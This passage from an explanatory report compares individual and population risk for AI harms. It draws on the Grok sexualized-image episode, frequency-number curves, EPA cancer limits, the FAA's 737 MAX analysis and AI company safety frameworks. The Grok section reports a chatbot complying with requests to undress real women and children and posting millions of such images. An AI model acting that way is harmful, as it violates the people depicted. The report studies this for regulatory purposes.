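Only the third row shows a risk that any individual faces. A pensioner with a 1 in 200 chance of losing their savings has good reason to worry, but a developer that reported harm per user could describe the same fraud as negligible. The rate per user would halve if another billion people signed up and harmed no one, although the number of victims would stay at 2,000.

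The last row can help in choosing safeguards. Blocking one scammer prevents 10 cases a year, while a restriction on everyone inconveniences 5 million harmless users for each scammer it stops.

A model can also make attempts easier, which the formula leaves out. If each scammer could manage only 10 attempts a year without the model, there would be 200 × 10 × 0.01 = 20 successes instead of the 300 with it. The model then adds 280 successes and 2,800 victims. It may also attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

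Developers seldom know any of these factors well. If each of the four were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 81. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may not even know how many people use it. Li and colleagues found that where reports identified the tool used to make a fake nude image, the tool was built on a downloadable model.

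### The sexualized images made with Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter a photo and it posts the result publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, trace a surge of requests to December 31, 2025, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then asked Grok to undress women and children in real photos. The account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

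The New York Times, where Conger and colleagues work, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, each estimated how many of the images were sexualized:

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of men, women or children |
| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| Share sexualized | At least 41% | 65% |
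| Estimated total | 1.8 million in 9 days | 3.0 million in 11 days |

The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and staff checked a selection. The Center also used AI and counted people in sexual positions, underwear or swimwear. In a random sample of 20,000, chance alone would shift a share of 65% by less than one percentage point, so the gap between the estimates must come mostly from their definitions and methods. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a separate one-day count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 such images an hour, or 160,000 a day. The newspaper's estimate averages 200,000 a day, and the three results are close enough to make the scale credible.

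The estimate for children is less certain. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center found 101 sexualized images of likely children in its sample and scaled this up to 23,338 on X. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could also have inflated the count. The sample had about 13,000 sexualized images, so if the Center's method mistook an adult for a child in one of every 1,000, about 13 of the 101 would show adults. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images, but that figure is a central estimate, so the true number could be lower.

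Dividing the number of images by the number of users gives a ratio that is hard to interpret. Vergnolle cites an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in late 2025, so three million images would be one for every 28 users. One user can make hundreds of such images, so the ratio doesn't show what share of users made them. Nor does it measure risk to users, since the victims are the people in the photos. The user count may also include people who use only Grok's app or website, while the image counts cover only public posts on X.

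The rate per image is more informative about the product. A share of 41% or 65% means sexualizing people was one of the main uses of Grok's public image tool that week, and the tool's safeguards were failing. But the rate can't show how many people the tool harmed. If each person appeared in 10 of the 3 million images, there were 300,000 victims, and if each appeared in 100, there were 30,000. Neither the 41% estimate nor the 65% estimate established who had consented.

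X limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers on January 8 and soon afterwards announced a block on showing real people in revealing clothing. After these changes, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about 2 million public Grok conversations from February 19 to March 27, and could analyze 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 a user had asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had complied. That is 3% of the analyzed image conversations and about 1 in 1,300 of all those collected.

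The 65% and 3% figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether the restrictions reduced abuse. The Center counted any sexualized image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about a real person. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and don't claim to know whether abuse fell. They also couldn't verify consent, although in all but 57 cases the user referred to the person in the picture as someone other than themselves.

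The cases of abuse in the study came from 839 users, 4.2% of those who had asked for images. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases, or about 34 each, while the roughly 670 users who appeared only once accounted for 44%. Banning the nine would have left most of the abuse in place. Some of the users who appeared once were probably repeat abusers, since the researchers saw only a sample of conversations and would have missed many of each user's requests.

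To calculate an individual risk for victims, researchers need a list of the people who could have been targeted. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, used the 720 members of the European Parliament. They searched for every member's name on 200 websites connected with sexual deepfakes, whichever tool had made the images. They found 46 women, about one in six of the women members, and four men. These totals include members whose names appeared on pages linking to "nudifier" apps or in search records of deleted pages. Manipulated images of eight members, all women, were still online, roughly one in 35 of the women members. Both proportions are prevalences, so they don't give the risk per year, but they describe the danger to a woman in politics far better than a rate per chatbot user.

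British and European regulators had still not reached a decision on X by late 2026. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reported in October that Ofcom, the British regulator, would next decide whether X had met its legal duties. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk.

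### Many separate deaths or one disaster

The people in the Grok images were separate victims of separate requests. Other harms would strike many people in one event. A technology that kills 100 people a year, one at a time, has the same expected annual toll as one with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people at once. If both expose the same number of people, the average individual risk is also the same.

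If the separate deaths are independent, the yearly toll has a standard deviation of 10, so it will nearly always be between 80 and 120. For the disaster, the standard deviation is about 3,160, and the toll is zero in 999 years out of 1,000.

There are practical reasons to fear the disaster more. Investigators can study the first few separate deaths and prevent later ones, but a single disaster may give no warning. It can also overwhelm hospitals and destroy the families and institutions that would have helped survivors recover. Nobody can check the yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 by waiting, because by the rule of three it would take about 3,000 years without a disaster to show that the chance was below that level.

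On the other side, the disaster technology will probably kill nobody in our lifetimes, and a death in a disaster is no greater a loss to the victim than a death on its own. A government that spends more to prevent each disaster death than each isolated death may save fewer people in total. People disagree about whether expected deaths should settle the matter, but a regulator who wants to treat the two technologies differently needs to know more than the expected number of deaths.

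### Frequency-number curves

Regulators of industrial accidents get that information from societal risk, the frequency of single events that harm many people. They usually plot it as a frequency-number (F-N) curve. For each number of deaths N, the curve gives the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people.

Suppose a chemical plant could have three kinds of accident. One would kill 10 people and has a yearly frequency of 100 in a million, another would kill 50 at 10 in a million, and the worst would kill 200 at 1 in a million. The curve adds them up from the deadliest:

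- 200 or more deaths: 1 in a million
- 50 or more deaths: 1 + 10 = 11 in a million
- 10 or more deaths: 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 in a million

A risk analysis of such a plant generally produces a map of the individual risk at each location and an F-N curve of the societal risk, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*. Replacing a single house with a stadium would change the F-N curve but not the individual risk at that spot.

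A regulator sets an acceptability criterion by drawing a limit line on the same chart. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains that the plant's curve should in principle stay below this line. The steeper the line, the stricter it is on large accidents. If accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, the line gives each expected death about the same weight whatever the size of the accident, but if they must be 100 times rarer, it is deliberately stricter on disasters.

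Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published a single point instead of a line. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts often extend this point into a line on which accidents with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. The traditional Dutch guideline starts at 10 deaths and a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, and requires accidents with ten times the deaths to be 100 times rarer:

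| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended | Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The chemical plant easily passes the British test, because its frequency for 50 or more deaths is 11 in a million, or about 1 in 91,000. It fails the Dutch test at every point, exceeding the limit by a factor of 11 at 10 deaths and 40 at 200 deaths.

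The two countries also set limits on individual risk. The British limit for members of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and the Dutch limit for people in their homes is 1 in a million. TU Delft calculates that lifelong exposure to risk at the British limit would shorten an average person's life by 117 days, and at the Dutch limit by one day.

The British and Dutch criteria have different roles, so these numbers alone don't show that the Dutch are far stricter. *Tolerable or Acceptable* (2005) warns that even identical figures can mean different things in the two countries, because their laws and histories differ. In Britain the limit marks what is intolerable, and a company whose risk is below it must still reduce that risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

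Both countries have also been more flexible about societal risk than about individual risk. The Dutch limit on individual risk was legally binding, but authorities could exceed the societal guideline if they justified it. HSE once estimated that about 50 of some 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded its criterion for 50 deaths. But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers such sites, describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction where the risk is purely societal. HSE instead asks companies to adopt cheap improvements voluntarily.

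A limit on the risk from each site also allows a large total risk when there are many sites. If all 1,400 sites had exactly the British limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, the country could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths about every three and a half years. A limit for each AI model would have the same weakness if many developers released models that just met it.

AI has no established F-N curve, because nobody has good data on how often its worst accidents happen. The nearest substitute is expert opinion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 272 experts' estimates of how likely 24 kinds of AI risk were to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. Assuming no new safeguards, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24. The highest in the published ranking of severe risks was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

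These estimates can't be plotted directly on an F-N curve. The study's definition of a catastrophe, like the thresholds in some AI laws and company policies, combines different kinds of harm, including more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more, which would make $100 billion equivalent to at most 10,000 deaths. An outcome such as mass unemployment could also build up over years without any single event. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in five years, the chance of at least one would be 85%, which suggests that the categories overlap heavily or the estimates are too high.

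### When one model serves everyone

AI models can also turn ordinary harms into large events. Users of the same model share its faults, so its failures are correlated, meaning that a failure for one user makes a failure for another more likely. For example, an update could make the model worse at recognizing a medical emergency for every user on the same day.

Correlation increases the spread of the count without changing its expected value. Here are three patterns that all give Model A, the hypothetical chatbot with a billion users, its expected 100 cases a year:

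| Pattern | Cases in an ordinary year | Cases in a bad year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cases | about 100 | none occur | 10 |
| A faulty update in 1 year out of 10 | about 50 | about 550 | 150 |
| A faulty update in 1 year out of 1,000 | about 50 | about 50,050 | 1,580 |

For N users who each have a risk p, the variance of the count (the square of the standard deviation) is:

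variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between any two users' outcomes, which is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if both users always suffer the harm together. In the last row of the table, ρ is about 0.000025. An analyst comparing pairs of users would not notice a correlation that small, but across a billion users it makes the standard deviation 158 times larger than it would be if their outcomes were independent.

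Splitting the users among several models reduces the spread in yearly cases if the models' faults are independent. Suppose ten developers each serve 100 million people, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a fault that adds 5,000 cases. The expected count is still 100, but the standard deviation falls from 1,580 to about 500. However, the chance that at least one developer has a fault in a given year rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The benefit would be smaller for real models, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods, and a request that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat another's.

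Misuse can also be correlated across users. The number of images Grok posted rose 14-fold in nine days because many people discovered the same use for it at once. A forecast of January's abuse based on December's average rate would have been far too low, even with a perfect count of December's cases.

A correlated failure can be hard to recognize as one event. An explosion kills people in one place at one time, but a faulty update could harm 50,000 people in their own homes over several months. If doctors and journalists reported these cases as unrelated, the harm would never appear as a large event on an F-N curve. To group the cases correctly, investigators would need to know which version of the model each person had used.

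A good safety record is also less reassuring when failures are correlated. In the last pattern in the table, 99% of ten-year periods contain no bad year. A developer that counted every case for ten years would therefore most likely conclude that its model causes 50 cases a year, half the true average, and would have no data on the fault that causes the other half.

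## How cancer and aviation regulators combine the two units

US regulators of cancer-causing chemicals and of passenger aircraft have long faced cases where individual risk and population risk support different decisions. Cancer regulators tolerated a higher individual risk when they expected few cases, and the aviation regulator set a separate limit for each unit.

### What agencies did about 132 cancer risks

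*Cancer risk management*, a 1987 article by Travis, Richter and colleagues in *Environmental Science & Technology*, reviewed 132 federal decisions about carcinogens. In each case an agency had estimated the risk before deciding whether to regulate. Individual risk here is the lifetime chance of cancer for the most exposed person, and population risk is the number of cancer deaths expected per year.

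The researchers found one level of individual risk above which agencies always acted and another below which they never did. Both levels were lower when the population risk was high:

| | Few expected deaths | Very large population risk |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies always acted above | 4 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Agencies never acted below | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |

The 3 in 10,000 level applies as expected deaths approach 250 a year, and the 1 in 1 million level applies when the whole country is exposed. The lower row gives the de minimis level, the risk regulators treat as too small to act on. Sadowitz and Graham (1995) summarize the upper row more loosely in *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks*, writing that regulators act fairly consistently on risks of 1 in 1,000.

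Between the two levels, agencies regulated a risk if doing so cost less than about $2 million per life saved and did not otherwise, although Travis and colleagues had cost data for only 23 chemicals. Above the upper level, agencies regulated regardless of cost.

Travis and colleagues looked at 58 decisions, with exposed populations from 9,700 to 230 million, and found no strong correlation between the size of the population and the likelihood of regulation. This is compatible with the table, because a large population can still have a small population risk. If 230 million people each had a lifetime risk of 1 in a billion, we would expect 0.23 cases in 70 years.

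The de minimis levels were a compromise between individual risk and the expected number of cases. If 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer, one case is expected. If 230 million people each face a 1 in a million risk, 230 cases are expected. The second population is 23,000 times larger, but the tolerated individual risk is only 100 times lower. A regulator who cared only about individual risk would have kept the same level for both populations, while one who cared only about the number of cases would have lowered it 23,000-fold for the larger one.

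EPA explained this reasoning when it declined to regulate radioactive emissions from plants that make phosphorus. It acknowledged that the risk to the people most exposed was relatively high and might alone have justified regulation. But it weighed that risk against the cost and the expected total of less than one cancer death a year.

The pattern shows what agencies did, mostly under President Reagan, but doesn't show that they were right. Only six of the decisions behind the table date from before 1980, when regulators generally agreed on a de minimis level of 1 in a million regardless of population. The estimates are also upper limits. For the sweetener saccharin, the estimate was 1,200 deaths a year, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said the true number could be as low as zero. For almost a third of the population risks, agencies had multiplied the most exposed person's risk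 by the number of people, which overstates the number of cases when most people are less exposed.

### The benzene policy

EPA turned a similar compromise into a rule in 1989, when it set limits on benzene, an industrial chemical that can cause leukemia. The Clean Air Act required it to protect public health with an "ample margin of safety", which EPA interpreted in two steps. As Sadowitz and Graham describe them, EPA first protects the most exposed person from a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 10,000, regardless of cost. It then reduces the risk to 1 in a million for as many people as possible, taking into account cost, feasibility and scientific uncertainty. The 1-in-10,000 limit is presumptive, so EPA can depart from it if other evidence about the risk justifies it.

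The second step takes population size into account without setting a limit on cases. A policy that lowers the risk for a million people from 5 in a million to 1 in a million prevents four lifetime cases. One that lowers it for 1,000 people from 90 in a million to 1 in a million prevents about 0.09. Both count as progress, but the first policy brings a thousand times as many people down to the target.

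Rosenthal and colleagues report that EPA had also considered a limit on cases for benzene, which would have treated a source as acceptable if it caused less than one case of cancer a year. This limit alone would have given small communities little protection. If a factory had 10,000 neighbors and caused just under one case a year among them, their average lifetime risk would be nearly 70 in 10,000, which is nearly 70 times the limit EPA adopted for the most exposed person.

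A limit on individual risk has the opposite weakness. If 200 million people each faced a risk of 1 in 10,000, everyone would be within the limit, but the country could expect 20,000 cases over a lifetime, or nearly 300 a year. A food ingredient or a chatbot can easily reach that many people, but a factory's emissions rarely do, so EPA could rely mainly on individual risk for factories.

Congress kept the benzene approach when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. Companies must first install the best pollution controls the law requires, and EPA then assesses the remaining risk. If the most exposed person's risk is below 1 in a million, the source needs no further limit. EPA still applied the presumptive limit of 1 in 10,000 in 2024, when it tightened the rules on ethylene oxide from chemical plants.

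### De minimis levels in practice

Other cancer rules use very different numbers. The following come from Sadowitz and Graham and from Rosenthal and colleagues, and describe the rules of the early 1990s:

| Rule | Lifetime cancer risk | Purpose of the number |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, drug residues in meat | 1 in 1 million | Residues below it count as no residue |
| California's Proposition 65 | 1 in 100,000 | Companies must warn people exposed above it |
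| EPA, air pollution | 1 in 10,000 | Limit for the most exposed person |
| Workplace safety regulator | 1 in 1,000 | Benchmark for a significant risk |
| EPA, radon gas in homes | 1 in 100 | Level at which EPA recommends action |

FDA chose its level of 1 in a million partly because nearly the whole country eats meat, and it wanted essentially no risk for 200 million people. Sadowitz and Graham point out that some EPA offices later used the same level to protect a single hypothetical person with the highest possible exposure. That level allows up to 200 lifetime cancer cases among 200 million meat eaters, but at most 0.01 among a factory's 10,000 neighbors.

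The legal role of a limit also matters, as it did with the British and Dutch limits on industrial accidents. In the early 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted a lifetime risk of about 1 in 1,000 from radiation, while EPA's range for air pollutants and waste sites was 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. But the Commission required plants to do better than its limit where they practically could, and EPA tended to set ambitious limits and then grant exceptions. The two agencies concluded that their approaches had largely the same practical effect.

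### Limits that use both measures

Rosenthal and colleagues discuss several ways a legislature could write both units into law. It could set a stricter limit for the average person than for the most exposed one, and tighten that limit as the population grows. It could also cap the number of cases from each source, but in their example of 250 waste sites, such a cap would still allow 200 cases a year in total.

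A third proposal, which they attribute to other risk analysts, is to limit the product of the two measures:

maximum individual risk × expected cases ≤ 1 in 10,000

A source is exactly at this limit if it causes one case and the most exposed person faces a risk of 1 in 10,000. If it causes only 0.1 cases, that person's risk can be as high as 1 in 1,000.

We can work out how strict the rule is for populations of different sizes. If N people all face the same risk p, the expected number of cases is Np and the product is Np². The highest allowed p is then the square root of 1/(10,000 × N), so a population 100 times larger must have one tenth of the individual risk:

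| People exposed | Highest allowed individual risk | Expected cases at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

These allowed risks cover the same range as the de minimis levels that Travis and colleagues found in agencies' decisions. Rosenthal and colleagues rightly call the rule mathematically arbitrary, because nothing in the idea of risk requires multiplying the two measures. They note that another formula could give more weight to protecting individuals or to reducing cases. But the rule leads to roughly the same compromise that regulators had reached without it.

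The rule also produces a surprising tie between the two hypothetical chatbots. Model A has a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million and 100 expected cases, and Model B has a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 and one expected case. Multiplying risk by expected cases gives 0.00001 for both. If all of A's risk fell on 1% of its users, its maximum individual risk would rise to 1 in 100,000, and A would score 100 times worse than B.

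Reporting on parts of a source separately gets around both this rule and a cap on cases. If a developer split Model A's users into ten equal groups, each group's product would be a tenth of the original.

### How the FAA calculates the risk from an aircraft fault

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety in the United States, calculates both units when someone discovers a fault in aircraft already in service. Its procedure is the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) sets out the main formulas. For a fault that occurs at a constant rate, they amount to:

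individual risk = faults per flight hour × chance that a fault causes an accident × share of the people on board who die

fleet risk = individual risk × flight hours remaining for the whole fleet

Individual risk is the chance that a passenger dies because of the fault during one hour of flight. Fleet risk is a population risk, measured in accidents weighted by the share of people on board who die, so an accident that kills half of them counts as 0.5. To get expected deaths, analysts multiply the fleet risk by the number of people on board.

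The FAA's 2011 handbook has separate guidelines for whether a fault needs correcting and whether aircraft may fly in the meantime:

| Decision | Fleet risk | Individual risk per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the fault | Above 0.02 weighted accidents over the fleet's remaining life | Above 1 in 10 million |
| Limit flights until the repair | Above 3 deaths before the repair is complete | Above 1 in 1 million |
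| Stop passenger flights | No guideline | Above 1 in 100,000 |

The first row's fleet figure is for commercial passenger aircraft. Exceeding either limit in that row can be enough to require a correction. In the second row, the fleet limit determines how soon the repair must be finished. If the risk exceeds the individual limit in that row, the FAA should keep passenger flights to a minimum. For comparison, the average passenger's risk of dying in an accident of any cause is around 1 in 100 million per flight hour, according to the handbook.

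Fleet risk is individual risk times flight hours, so the two limits for correcting a fault meet at 200,000 flight hours, where an individual risk of 1 in 10 million per flight hour adds up to 0.02 weighted accidents. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years flies 90,000 hours, so the fleet limit is stricter for any fleet of three or more new aircraft. The individual limit mainly protects people who fly on a few unusually dangerous aircraft.

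An example in a draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* illustrates the fleet limit with an invented aircraft model. A part in the model's entertainment system short-circuits about once per million flight hours. Engineers estimate that 1 in 9 of these short circuits burns through the part's case, 1 in 20 of those starts an uncontrollable fire, and 9 in 10 such fires cause a crash. About 1 in 200 short circuits would therefore cause a crash, which would kill 68% of the people on board.

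The individual risk is 3.5 in a billion per flight hour, about 1/28 of the limit. But the fleet has about 8.5 million hours left to fly, so the fleet risk is 0.03 weighted accidents, above the limit of 0.02. The manufacturer must therefore correct a fault that adds almost nothing to any passenger's risk. The repairs take an average of two years, and the fleet risk over that time is only 0.003 weighted accidents, so the aircraft can keep flying until they are repaired.

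An average can also hide dangerous flights. Under the FAA draft, analysts must calculate individual risk for a riskier subset of flights, such as those on aircraft with another known defect, if they expect at least ten such flights. They must not base it on a worst case that is merely possible. This is a practical definition of the most exposed person because it requires evidence that people will face the higher risk.

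### The 737 MAX

The best-known use of TARAM followed the crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia in October 2018. A faulty sensor had caused the aircraft's flight control software, MCAS, to push the nose down. On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency order reminding pilots how to respond, and on December 3 it completed a TARAM analysis of the remaining risk.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, the analysis assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years, with one crew in 100 failing to respond correctly when the software misfired. It predicted more than 15 fatal crashes, or about one every two years, if the software was not corrected. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the results as 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths. The crash figure is about 770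 times the fleet limit of 0.02.

The risk to each passenger looks much less alarming. If every aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would fly 432 million hours, and the average risk would be about 1 in 28 million per flight hour, below the individual limit of 1 in 10 million. A passenger on a three-hour flight would face a risk of about 1 in 9 million from this fault. An agency that looked only at individual risk might have decided the software did not need correcting.

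The FAA decided that Boeing had to change the software and expected the change by July 2019, but let the aircraft fly in the meantime. Boeing kept delivering them, adding nearly 150 in the five months after the crash and bringing the fleet to 387. Each delivery increased the population risk without changing the risk to a passenger on any given flight.

Whether the FAA should have grounded the aircraft in December depends on the risk during the seven months before July. The prediction of 15 crashes does not settle this by itself, because it assumed the fleet was never corrected. With an average of 400 aircraft in service over those months, the same rate gives about 0.025 crashes, or a 1 in 40 chance of one, and about five expected deaths. This rough estimate is close to the guideline of three deaths, whereas the lifetime risk was hundreds of times over its limit.

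Boeing made a similar defense. It told FlightGlobal that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's, and that the FAA's review board had considered the emergency order and Boeing's instructions to pilots sufficient until the software was ready. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, bringing the deaths in the two accidents to 346. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after another TARAM analysis supported doing so.

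The second crash suggests that the December estimate was far too low. Even if all 387 aircraft had flown throughout the four months after the emergency order, the predicted chance of a crash in that time would have been only about 1.4%. The crash could have come early by chance, but there was already reason to doubt the assumption about pilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator. FAA guidance assumed four seconds, and Boeing had no record of telling the FAA about the slower response.

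The result depends on that assumption. If half of all crews had failed to respond correctly, instead of one in 100, the predicted number of crashes would have been 770 and the individual risk would have been about 1 in 560,000 per flight hour. At that level, the guidelines call for keeping passenger flights to a minimum. Calculating both the number of crashes and the individual risk did not protect against this error, because both calculations used the same guess about pilots.

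### Criticisms of the method

Congress then commissioned the National Academies' study. According to The Columbian, the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the expert panel, so the panel's criticisms concern the method in general.

The National Academies found that TARAM has no proper way to assess how reliably crews will act, although safety often depends on their actions. Nuclear regulators and NASA use simulator data to estimate the probability of human error, then adjust it for training, fatigue and stress. When the FAA lacked data on the chance that a fault would lead to an accident, it mostly relied on engineers' judgment.

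The FAA also compared a single best estimate with each limit, but the National Academies recommended considering the whole range of plausible values. For example, an estimate of 0.01 weighted accidents would pass the limit of 0.02, but if the plausible range runs from 0.001 to 0.1, regulators can't be confident that the fault is acceptable. In such cases, the National Academies panel suggested collecting more data or relying more on backup systems and safety margins.

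Some of the weaknesses were organizational. The FAA had no documented process for independent experts to check its analyses, and after a retirement it had only one specialist in the method. It had derived its limits from accidents between 2002 and 2006 and had not updated them in a decade. It also had no documented rule for when to add up the risks from separate faults in the same type of aircraft. Ten faults could each pass with a fleet risk of 0.019, although their combined risk would be 0.19.

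The National Academies panel judged the definitions of fleet and individual risk reasonable, and emphasized that senior officials should see and understand the results. The FAA's draft revision keeps both measures. When uncertainty is high, it recommends testing how much the result changes under other assumptions, especially about human behavior. It also adds a stricter guideline of one expected death, instead of three, for the period before a repair meant to prevent a second catastrophic crash on a passenger airline.

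### What carries over to AI models

An AI regulator could set parallel limits like the FAA's, such as a yearly risk of at most 1 in a million per user and at most ten cases a year. Model A would fail only the limit on cases, with 100, and Model B would fail only the limit on individual risk, with 1 in 100,000. The regulator would not need to decide which model was worse, since both would need correcting. It would still have to choose the numbers, and those used for cancer and aviation are poor guides. A fleet limit of 0.02 deaths, applied to a billion users, would allow each user a risk of 1 in 50 billion, and no developer could demonstrate a risk that low.

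The FAA's limits also apply to a single fault, not to everything that can go wrong with an aircraft. A comparable rule for AI would apply to, for example, an update that made a model flatter its users. It would determine whether the developer had to correct the update and how long people could keep using it in the meantime. Developers can often restore an earlier version of a model within days, while airlines may need years to replace a part in every aircraft, so there is less reason to tolerate a known fault in a chatbot for months, provided the earlier version is safer.

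Added risk has a direct equivalent in aviation. The FAA draft uses the example of an emergency exit that won't open. Some passengers would die in a fire even if the exit worked, so analysts count only the extra deaths caused by the faulty exit. Counting only the extra cases is harder for psychosis or suicide among chatbot users, because researchers know much less about what would have happened without the chatbot.

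A limit for the most exposed person is harder to adapt. EPA can use a factory's emissions, the wind and where people live to estimate who breathes the most benzene. For a chatbot, the person at greatest risk may be someone who uses it for an hour a week but is already close to a psychotic episode. A regulator can't identify that person from hours of use, and developers rarely know their users' medical histories. The regulator might instead set a limit for a group it can define, such as teenagers or people who show signs of delusions in their chats, though an average for the group could still hide a few people at much higher risk.

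The FAA has accurate records of flight hours, and fatal airliner crashes almost never go unnoticed. Chatbot developers know how much people use their products but have no comparable count of serious harm. Cancer regulators also lack a direct count, since nobody can tell which cancers came from a low dose of a chemical. They set limits using an agreed method, usually extrapolating from high doses in animals on the cautious assumption that risk is proportional to dose. AI developers have no agreed method for estimating how many injuries result from bad replies. The least certain part of the calculation is how people will respond when the system fails, as it was with the 737 MAX pilots, and an error there would distort individual risk and population risk equally.

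A fixed failure rate can't represent people who are trying to cause harm. Unlike a faulty sensor, a scammer will try new prompts until one works and then share it. The Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) can include bystanders on the ground, so a regulator could count third parties harmed by AI in the same way, but would have to revise the estimated rate whenever users discovered a new method of causing harm. An expected count of people harmed also wouldn't show whether one fault could harm many people at once, which is why regulators of industrial accidents use frequency-number criteria.

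Finally, a separate limit for each fault would let small risks add up in AI models, as it does in aircraft. If a regulator allowed each fault to harm up to ten people a year, a model with 50 faults just below that limit could harm nearly 500 people a year and still pass every review.

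## What AI developers and laws report and limit

No major AI developer has published limits like the FAA's. In their safety frameworks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't state a tolerable rate of harm per user or number of cases. They define levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs at each level. Most laws that cover these companies define how large a single disaster, a company or a user base must be before certain duties apply.

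### Company safety frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which it defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition counts victims, as population risk does, but leaves out how likely the harm is. OpenAI uses it to choose which capabilities to track, namely biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A chatbot that killed thousands of users a year by recommending wrong doses of medicine would fit the definition without crossing any capability threshold.

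OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a High and a Critical threshold for each tracked capability. A model that reaches one needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for meeting this standard, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized it as still "super vague" and unclear about how much assurance would be enough. Two OpenAI employees who agreed exactly on a model's risk could still disagree about whether it was sufficiently small, whereas an FAA analyst can compare a fleet risk of 0.03 with a limit of 0.02.

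OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, but still describes the older framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The older framework's death toll for severe harm is "thousands," at least 40 times as many, so an accident could count under the new document and fall far short of severe harm under the older one.

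For weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm, which are most of what a population risk calculation needs. But it has not published a number to compare the result with. It uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a capability tier, then weighs the tier, the scale and probability of harm, and the safeguards to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its approach to manipulation of the public is still exploratory, and it expects monitoring after release to be more useful than tests beforehand.

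Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals only with catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and deliberately avoids any legal definition of the term. One threshold covers AI that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This limits added risk, but "significantly" could mean an extra chance of 1 in 100 a year or 1 in a million.

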